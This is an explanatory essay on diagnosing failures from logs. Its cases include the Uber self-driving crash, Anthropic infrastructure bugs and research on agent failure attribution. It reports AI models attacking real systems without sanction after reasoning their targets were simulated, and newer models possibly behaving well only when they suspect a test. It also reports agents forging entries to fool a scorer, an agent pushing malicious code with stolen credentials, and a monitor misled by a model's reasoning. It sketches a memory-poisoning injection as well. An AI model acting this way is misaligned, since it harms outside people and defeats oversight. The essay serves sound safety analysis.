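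On average, Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%, and even 4% is bad when the prohibition is explicit.

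This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's replays, in which a single flat statement stopped the model. But the two experiments used different incidents. Anthropic also put its statement in the latest tool result, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic found that reminders lose their effect within a few turns, which could explain at least part of the difference.

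Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument in its answers that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although it really was 2026. Some arguments were circular. For example, the model argued that the exercise must be solvable and the maintainer was the only way in, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

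All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Less capable Claude models made fewer invalid arguments, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't attribute them to a lack of ability. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning". The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the maintainer was real and researchers are more likely to notice a bad argument when its conclusion is false. The pattern still fits Anthropic's finding from a separate incident that the model discounted evidence against continuing.

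Six of the seven models in this comparison, not just Mythos 5, showed a gap between answers and actions: they frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question's wording. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of them. In many attacks there was also no excuse to examine, because the models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

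### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, 23 October, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic and AISI had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is not entirely independent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they compared, but differed over why newer models were much less aggressive. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had simply recognised the test.

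AISI's doubt comes from a larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Three newer Claude models tried this much less often, Opus 5 in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also mentioned a possible alignment test in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

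Anthropic had reported some evidence for its side in September. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done within the rules. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of the model a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy's median score was 2 and the released model's was 4. This is a fairly direct test of the training's effect, since both versions started from the same point. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, so the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising simulations.

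Later data doesn't settle the dispute. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's figures for how often awareness of a test shaped a model's choices in Anthropic's audits. They rise from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Settling the dispute requires that estimate. If newer models still held back in scenarios they took to be real, AISI's explanation would be much weaker.

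AISI and Anthropic also lean towards different explanations for the biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they acknowledge that they lack details of the training. Anthropic, which has those details, found milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and in 2.0% late in that stage. It takes this drop as a sign that the rewards did not directly encourage the habit. The drop is evidence against AISI's suspicion but doesn't refute it, since the severe cases may have a different cause from the mild ones, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

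### When written reasoning is better evidence

Both organisations still treat chains of thought as useful evidence. Anthropic trusts them and answers to follow-up questions more than its replays or its tools for reading internal values, because researchers have the most experience interpreting both. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the incident at all without the model's reasoning.

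Some reasoning deserves more trust than the hint experiments suggest. A model can follow a hint such as "a professor favours C" without working anything out or writing about it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that reasoning is much harder to leave out when the model needs the written steps to do the task. For the loan, a small model might need to write out the debts to add them up, but a postcode could influence any model without appearing in its reasoning.

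An investigator can check whether the written steps matter by editing them. Anthropic tested this on its research model, starting from the point where the model had recognised a real company. The model backed off in every replay when its next piece of reasoning began with an inserted statement that the surroundings were real, and in none when the inserted statement was that they were simulated. So the text in a chain of thought can control what the model does next. Inserted text may not affect the model exactly as its own reasoning does, but the test at least separates reasoning that can affect the action from mere commentary.

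The stated reason may also predict which changes to the evidence will matter. Claude Opus 4.7, in another of Anthropic's incidents, wrote openly that its target was a real website, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise. If that was its reason, proof that the site was real should have made no difference, and a notice that access was forbidden should have stopped it. The replays came out much as predicted:

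| Added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining actions only read information. Here the testimony accurately described what the conduct depended on, even though the assumption was careless. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

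The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the reasoning exposes the conduct or excuses it. Agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident wrote that they were falsifying entries to fool a scorer. That was fairly strong evidence, because it revealed a plan that would have been easier to leave out. The statement "The target is only simulated" is weaker evidence, because it excuses what the model went on to do. Admissions can also be wrong, and one prompted by a leading question is weaker evidence than an unprompted one.

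Finally, the log has to contain the full reasoning, not just a summary of it. Most of AISI's runs with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in the larger experiment came with only a summary, so the researchers ran each scenario once more with the full text and studied the models' reasoning in those extra runs. If the lender's provider returns only summaries, an investigator looking for the postcode can't tell whether the model never mentioned it or the summary left it out.

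## Which failures have investigators diagnosed from logs?

Anthropic and AISI largely agreed on what Mythos 5 had done but disagreed about why. This kind of disagreement is common in investigations that start from logs. Logs establish what happened, in what order, and under which software version. To explain why it happened, investigators also need design documents, tests and interviews, and sometimes evidence that the people involved were reluctant to share.

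### Vehicle, other, bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk, and the speed limit was 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

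| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
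| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly ahead |

Uber's software detected the pedestrian 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The log also shows that her predicted path usually went back to "static" when her classification changed. The log doesn't show why, so the NTSB needed Uber's account of the design.

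The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would follow the lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions, so a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds became a new object with no history. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Even a correct classification might not have helped much, because the software didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the tracked movement of someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian.

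The software had planned to slow down for a right turn ahead, so the SUV's speed fell from 44.8 mph to 43.2 mph before the software recognised an emergency. A reader who had only the logged speeds could mistake this for caution.

### The second before braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, then took no action to avoid it for one second. Uber had designed this delay, which it called "action suppression", but someone who had only the log might suspect a crashed program or an overloaded computer. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator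 could take over, but the software didn't alert her that the second had begun.

Once that second had passed, the software would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If hard braking couldn't prevent it, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The logged speeds and Uber's limits allow a rough estimate of how much difference these rules made. When the software recognised the emergency, the SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and had about 22 metres left. Police tests found that full braking would slow the car at about 9 metres per second squared on that road.

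```
stopping distance = speed^2 / (2 x deceleration)

at Uber's limit:     19.3^2 / (2 x 7)  =  26.6 m
at full braking:     19.3^2 / (2 x 9)  =  20.7 m
```

At Uber's limit on braking force, the car could not have stopped in time, but braking that hard at once would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20. The second limit, on how fast braking could build up, meant the car would take 1.4 seconds to brake that hard. With both limits, it would probably have hit her at 30 to 35 mph even without the one-second delay. Full braking without either limit might just have stopped it, although real brakes also need a moment to take hold. On this estimate, the braking limits mattered more than the delay, which is much more conspicuous in the log.

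The car may not have had to stop to avoid her, because she was walking out of its way. Uber had disabled the SUV's built-in automatic braking during self-driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which built the SUV, simulated how that system would have handled 20 variations of her walk. The SUV missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber also ran a simulation, in which software it had revised after the crash recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

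Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

### The operator's phone

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The driving log has very little on her. It shows that she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Most of the case against her and Uber came from elsewhere:

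| Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The software detected the pedestrian but misclassified her | Driving log and sensor playback |
| It discarded her past positions and delayed braking by design | Uber's description of the software |
| The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds | Video from a camera facing her |
| Her phone was streaming a television show | Records police obtained from the streaming companies |
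| An attentive driver could probably have avoided or softened the crash | Driving log, tests at the site, research on where drivers look |
| Uber rarely checked what its operators were doing | Interviews and company records |

The operator told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, and that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators flagged unusual events. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The camera had filmed her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and placing it low in the centre console. The phone was out of view there, so the video established only where she was looking. Investigators established what she was looking at from streaming records, which showed that her account had been playing a show for the whole trip.

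The forward-facing camera showed much less than a person could have seen, as NTSB staff found when they visited the road at the same hour. In its footage, the pedestrian emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have reacted in time. That would have helped the operator if investigators had trusted the video. In a police test, an officer driving the SUV slowly towards the site could see a stand-in with a bicycle when he was still 637 feet from the point of impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to start braking or steering.

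Uber, the company under investigation, supplied the main log. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber provided a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. An NTSB investigator examined the software with Uber's chief of staff for self-driving and a technical adviser from Volvo. The NTSB checked the car's movements against Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, and they matched. Those recorders had no data on how Uber's software classified objects, so the most important column of the timeline depends on Uber's records. Uber had little apparent reason to invent a sequence that made its software look so bad, but a more flattering record would have needed confirmation from a second source.

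Uber also had videos from earlier shifts, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber knew that operators were breaking the phone rules, because its occasional checks had caught 18 of them in the 11 months to February 2018. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped sending a second person in each car.

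### Three faults in August 2025

In the Tempe case, everyone knew which trip to examine. Anthropic had a harder problem in August 2025, when users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. At first, the complaints looked like the usual grumbling. As they persisted, the company investigated and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models, which Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes:

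| Fault | What went wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September |
| Token selection | A compiler bug could make the software discard the most likely token | From late August; last known affected model fixed on 12 September |

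The third fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared even at temperature zero. Parts of the software worked at different levels of numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed another bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens.

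The approximate method went wrong only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers reduced the fault to a short program that gave the right answer on ordinary processors but could fail on Google's AI chips. Anthropic sent the program to the Google team responsible for the compiler. The engineers could have seen the symptoms in a log of prompts and answers, but they had to experiment with the code to find the cause.

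Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs. The page listed two faults on 9 September. Three days later it added the older Opus 3 to the models affected by the second, because user complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug. The diagnosis of the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4 is only probable, because Anthropic could never reproduce it on that model. The company reversed the change there as a precaution.

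Anthropic knew when it had made each change. On 29 August, a routine adjustment to how it spread requests across servers made the routing fault much worse, and complaints jumped the same day. But nobody connected the two immediately, because the company had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. The timing is much easier to notice in a three-row table compiled afterwards than among all the changes a large company makes in a month.

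### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic had been running benchmarks throughout, and they did not detect the decline that users reported. Its explanation is partly that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The share of affected requests mattered too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer, and that the model normally scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions:

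```
drop at 0.8% misrouted (early August)   = 0.008 x 20 = 0.16 points
drop at 16% misrouted (worst hour)      = 0.16 x 20  = 3.2 points
standard error of the test score        = sqrt(0.8 x 0.2 / 1000) = 1.3 points
```

The early drop is far too small for such a test to detect. The test might detect the later one, but only if someone ran it at the right time on the servers customers were using. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

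An average also hides how unevenly the fault affected people. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them could have repeatedly received poor responses while the overall score barely changed. Not everyone thought more testing of this kind was the right remedy. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code.

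Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to user conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The company acknowledges that this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. More logging would not have solved this, because engineers would still have needed permission to read the logs. Anthropic chose to keep the restrictions and build better tools for investigating the conversations that users report. Users may reasonably prefer this, although faults nobody reports will take longer to find.

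A customer's own log would have been even less useful. It might have contained the model name, the prompt and the strange answer, but not which group of servers handled the request, information that only Anthropic had.

### Customers read their own logs

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code were again complaining, and this time some could analyse session files from their own work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem before changing code to making changes first. Logs are well suited to a question like this because they record the order of actions.

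The logs were less reliable evidence of what caused the decline. Claude wrote the version of the analysis that benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, using the user's data. It linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only what users saw on screen, not the reasoning itself.

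Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later gave three other causes. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a user returned to a session from an hour's break, when the software should have deleted it only once. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

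A log of each session's settings and full instructions would have revealed the first and third changes directly. The bug would have appeared as missing text in the requests sent to the model. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered, and took over a week to confirm the cause. Afterwards, the company had two of its models review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

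Anthropic's explanation doesn't quite match the customer's either. The posted analysis describes work getting worse in February, before any of the three changes. Anthropic had released a new model in Claude Code that month, which might account for the decline, but the comparison with January is hard to check because Claude had deleted the customer's logs from that month, leaving only a summary.

### An edited prompt and a missing crash file

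A prompt change can be simple to diagnose if the company keeps a history of edits. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI announced that someone had edited Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, telling it to give a particular response on a political subject. The company said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its normal review.

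An edit history can establish the time and wording of an edit, the account that made it and the lack of approval, but not the motive. xAI published neither the records nor the name of the person responsible, so outsiders have to trust its version of events. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on, which would let outsiders notice some later changes.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs had to show that a record of the crash existed. In 2019, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver said he had been reaching for a dropped phone. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the car's data from around the time of the crash, but Tesla said it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a specialist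 working for the plaintiffs then recovered traces from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the file to Tesla within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla then found the file on its servers.

The recovered traces proved that Tesla had received the data, but not whether it had concealed the file or lost track of it. Tesla denied any intention to hide it. The crash data also could not establish how to divide the blame between a distracted driver with his foot on the accelerator and a company that let him use Autopilot on that road. A federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla one third of the blame in August 2025 and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

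### Why some failures are easy to find

An investigator can find certain failures by comparing a record with something else. Grok's edited instructions differ from the approved ones. Claude Code's requests lack reasoning that they were designed to contain, and someone remembers using a tablet that recorded no touches. Logs are therefore most useful for establishing the order of events, the version and settings in use, missing steps and unauthorised changes. These are facts that software can usually record without understanding the decision.

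Uber's braking limits are a different case because, although the log can show that the software followed them, there was no better set of limits on file to compare them with. To criticise them, the NTSB had to consider what a test car on a public road ought to be able to do and what Uber should have expected. It knew, for instance, that Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks but did not design its software to account for them.

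### What agent incident reports would record

AI agents create more places for the cause to hide, because they take many steps and can store information for later. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts on what a report should contain when somebody attacks an agent. They want it to describe the whole sequence of steps leading to the incident, with message histories, execution logs and the systems to which the agent was connected. It should also cover:

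- which tools the agent used, and how much it was able to do without a person as well as how much it actually did;
- what it read from and wrote to its memory;
- which tasks it delegated to other agents, and where information passed from a less trusted source to a more trusted one;
- how several agents were arranged and what they told one another.

The memory entries matter because an attack can begin long before it does harm. Suppose the lender's model were an agent that kept notes between applications. An applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip telling it to treat a certain employer as risky, and the agent might save this as a note. Three months later, it refuses someone else who works there. The log of the second application could show the note but not its origin. An investigator would need the earlier record showing when the agent wrote the note and which document it was reading.

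The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the relevant articles don't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants material gradually. Pustozerova and colleagues base their proposals on expert opinion and have not tested whether investigators would solve more cases with these fields.

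They also do not settle what the reports are for. Someone who wants to reproduce an incident needs a working copy of the agent's tools, data and settings, while a court may care more about who has handled the evidence. Both purposes are reasons to keep a lot of material, some of it private or commercially sensitive. The experts worry about leaks and about attacks on the reporting system, since a detailed account of how an agent failed could help someone make it fail again.

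The general idea has wider support than the details do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents in the Singapore Consensus, which draws on more than 100 contributors. They caution that some of the ten are much easier to put into practice than others, and note that research on systems with several agents is still under way.

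## Can the faulty step be found in a very long record?

The fuller records that Pustozerova and colleagues propose would help an investigator only if she could find the relevant entry. The lender's log for one loan fits on a page, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and most of them will be fine. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying, from the record of a failed run, which agent was responsible and at which step it went wrong.

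### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. They write *Z* = 1 for a run that fails and *Z* = 0 for one that succeeds, so an error at step *t* is decisive if:

```
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding such steps, gives an example about film rankings. One agent fetches a table at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs a wrong count. Correcting either the comparison at step 16 or the count at step 19 would rescue the run. The human annotators blamed step 16, the earlier of the two.

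The log shows what followed the bad comparison but not what would have followed a good one, because that run never took place. Anyone who only reads the log has to guess. *DeFA* uses a language model to predict the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading alone can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure. They want investigators to run a counterfactual replay from the suspected step instead.

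Two careful annotators could blame different steps of the same run without misreading the log, because the definition of the faulty step is open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues assume that everything after the corrected step also goes right, but a real agent might fix the comparison and then get the count wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame a later agent if it had the job of catching the error and missed it, because the run could still be saved until then.

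### The 2025 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team called Magentic-One, with logs of 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

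The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It named the right step more often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but still only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, reading everything at once found the step less often than random guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

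*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a harder task, finding and classifying every error in a record. People had marked 841 errors in 148 records. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the location and the type right. The longest record ran to more than seven million tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about one million. Three of the eight models could not take the programming records at all. Scores tended to fall as records grew longer.

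### The best results of 2026

Newer models do much better on the short logs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of them, and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated runs. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) reported similar accuracy with a method that follows the dependencies between steps.

SOAP has the highest score on the hand-built team's logs. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues designed the method to deal with misleading symptoms (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026). If an agent clicks a wrong link at step 12, the next twenty steps may be full of error messages and failed retries. A reader who judges each step separately will probably pick one of the retries as the faulty step, because they look worse than the click.

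SOAP runs the log through a small open model and scores each step by how much the model's internal values differ from those for ordinary steps. It then estimates how heavily each later step draws on each earlier one and adds part of the later steps' scores to the scores of the steps they depend on. Suppose the wrong click scores 3 and the final retry scores 5. If the steps that depend on the click average 5, and SOAP adds 80% of that average, the click's total is 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Nothing depends on the final retry, so its total stays at 5, and SOAP picks the click as the faulty step.

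| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, hand-built team's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, not told the right answer | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 45% to 50% | Not tested |
| FALAT | 46% | 29% |
| SOAP | 48% | 34% |

The last column is based on very few runs. SOAP was tested on only half of the 58 logs, so its 34% is about ten runs out of 29, with a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points either way. That is too wide to rank SOAP above FALAT. The results are enough to show progress since 2025, but an investigator who trusted either method on a long log would look at the wrong step about two times in three.

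Part of the difficulty may be that a model's answers leave out information its internal values contain. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal values of a small model, Qwen 7B, found the faulty step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt that asked the same model directly.

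Missing data also makes the faulty step harder to find. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that this made at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs and settings. Their main method found the right step 17% of the time when given only the outputs, and 30% when given the inputs and settings as well. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised that to 33%, so most answers were still wrong.

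### Failures without a faulty step

A high score can also come from the way people wrote the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Replay could confirm a step that put success out of reach in only 66 (11%) of their 596 failed customer-service runs. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, and the label marked the point where it stopped. On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

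This shortcut doesn't explain the Who&When scores, since the best method that Zhao and colleagues tried there without a language model scored only 21%. But the 11% raises a more basic problem. If an agent at the lender took forty steps and never opened the second payslip, it could have done so at almost any step, so the question of which step was faulty may have no good answer.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. The study used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from small AI agents working in a simulated retailer's back office. A model reads the run, names a step and proposes one replacement action. Software restores the situation just before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It repeats this five times, then does the same with the original action, because the agent might succeed on another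 try without the replacement.

In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete email. Seven of the 13 models proposed a new email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original, so they scored 80 points (100% minus 20%). Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and success fell from three in five to none.

Grok 4.7 scored highest across all 62 runs, with 51 points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed with most other models about the faulty step in 87% of runs, the highest rate of any model, but came eighth at repair. Agreement about where a run went wrong is therefore a poor substitute for checking the diagnosis.

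The check depends on restoring the situation correctly. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis confirm that every recorded result repeats exactly, which is possible because their simulated office contains no chance events. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied a system in which tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed a problem. But they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common, because the saved state left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers.

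### Searching 481 million transcripts

These attribution tests start with a run already known to have failed, but an organisation with a large archive has to find that run first. Before Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real systems, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it left the search to an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target.

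The transcripts of that attack had been in storage for about seven months. The scan missed them because they were not among the 141,000 it covered, so reading those more carefully would not have helped.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to do the same. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

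Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a fairly easy test. A search that misses one incident in five would still have a 41% chance (0.8^4) of finding all four, if the misses are independent. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it ran the search. An incident that left no sign of internet access would not have reached Claude. A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled by what it reads, as Anthropic's monitor was when it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that its targets were simulated.

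### METR's AI analysts

METR had far fewer transcripts from the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, about 1,300, but many of them ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three investigators had six days on site, and reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

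The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but a snippet of an agent's reasoning often made little sense without much of the surrounding text, and the analysis was also hard to follow.

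The investigators did catch some errors. One analyst left out a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts, but it had made the differences up. METR expects that it missed other errors, and thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board, though those agents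 were taking part in the same attack.

METR could not rule out deliberate deception by its analysts either. About 5% of the agents in the incident were GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR worried that reading the transcripts might make the model more inclined to side with the agents. METR noticed no lies, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed them. It still used the analysts because it judged the investigation completely infeasible without them in the time it had.

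### In the record, but hard to find

A fact is easier to find in a log if it leaves a recognisable mark. A simple text search could find the agents that used the message board because their records contained its address. Faked commands have no such fixed wording. The agent that started the board had faked some of its entries, but METR's automated search for faking missed the evidence, which was in a transcript METR held.

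An organisation can measure how many faults a search misses before relying on it. It could plant transcripts with known faults in the archive, without describing them to whoever designs the search, and count how many the search finds. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, but it would be a better guide to the search's reliability than a search that finds nothing new.

The lender has the same problem on a smaller scale. In a few seconds, an auditor can list every refusal that Employee 0446 approved, because his number has its own field. But somebody has to reread the payslips to find the refusals in which the model misread one.

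## Can past records show how often a system is right?

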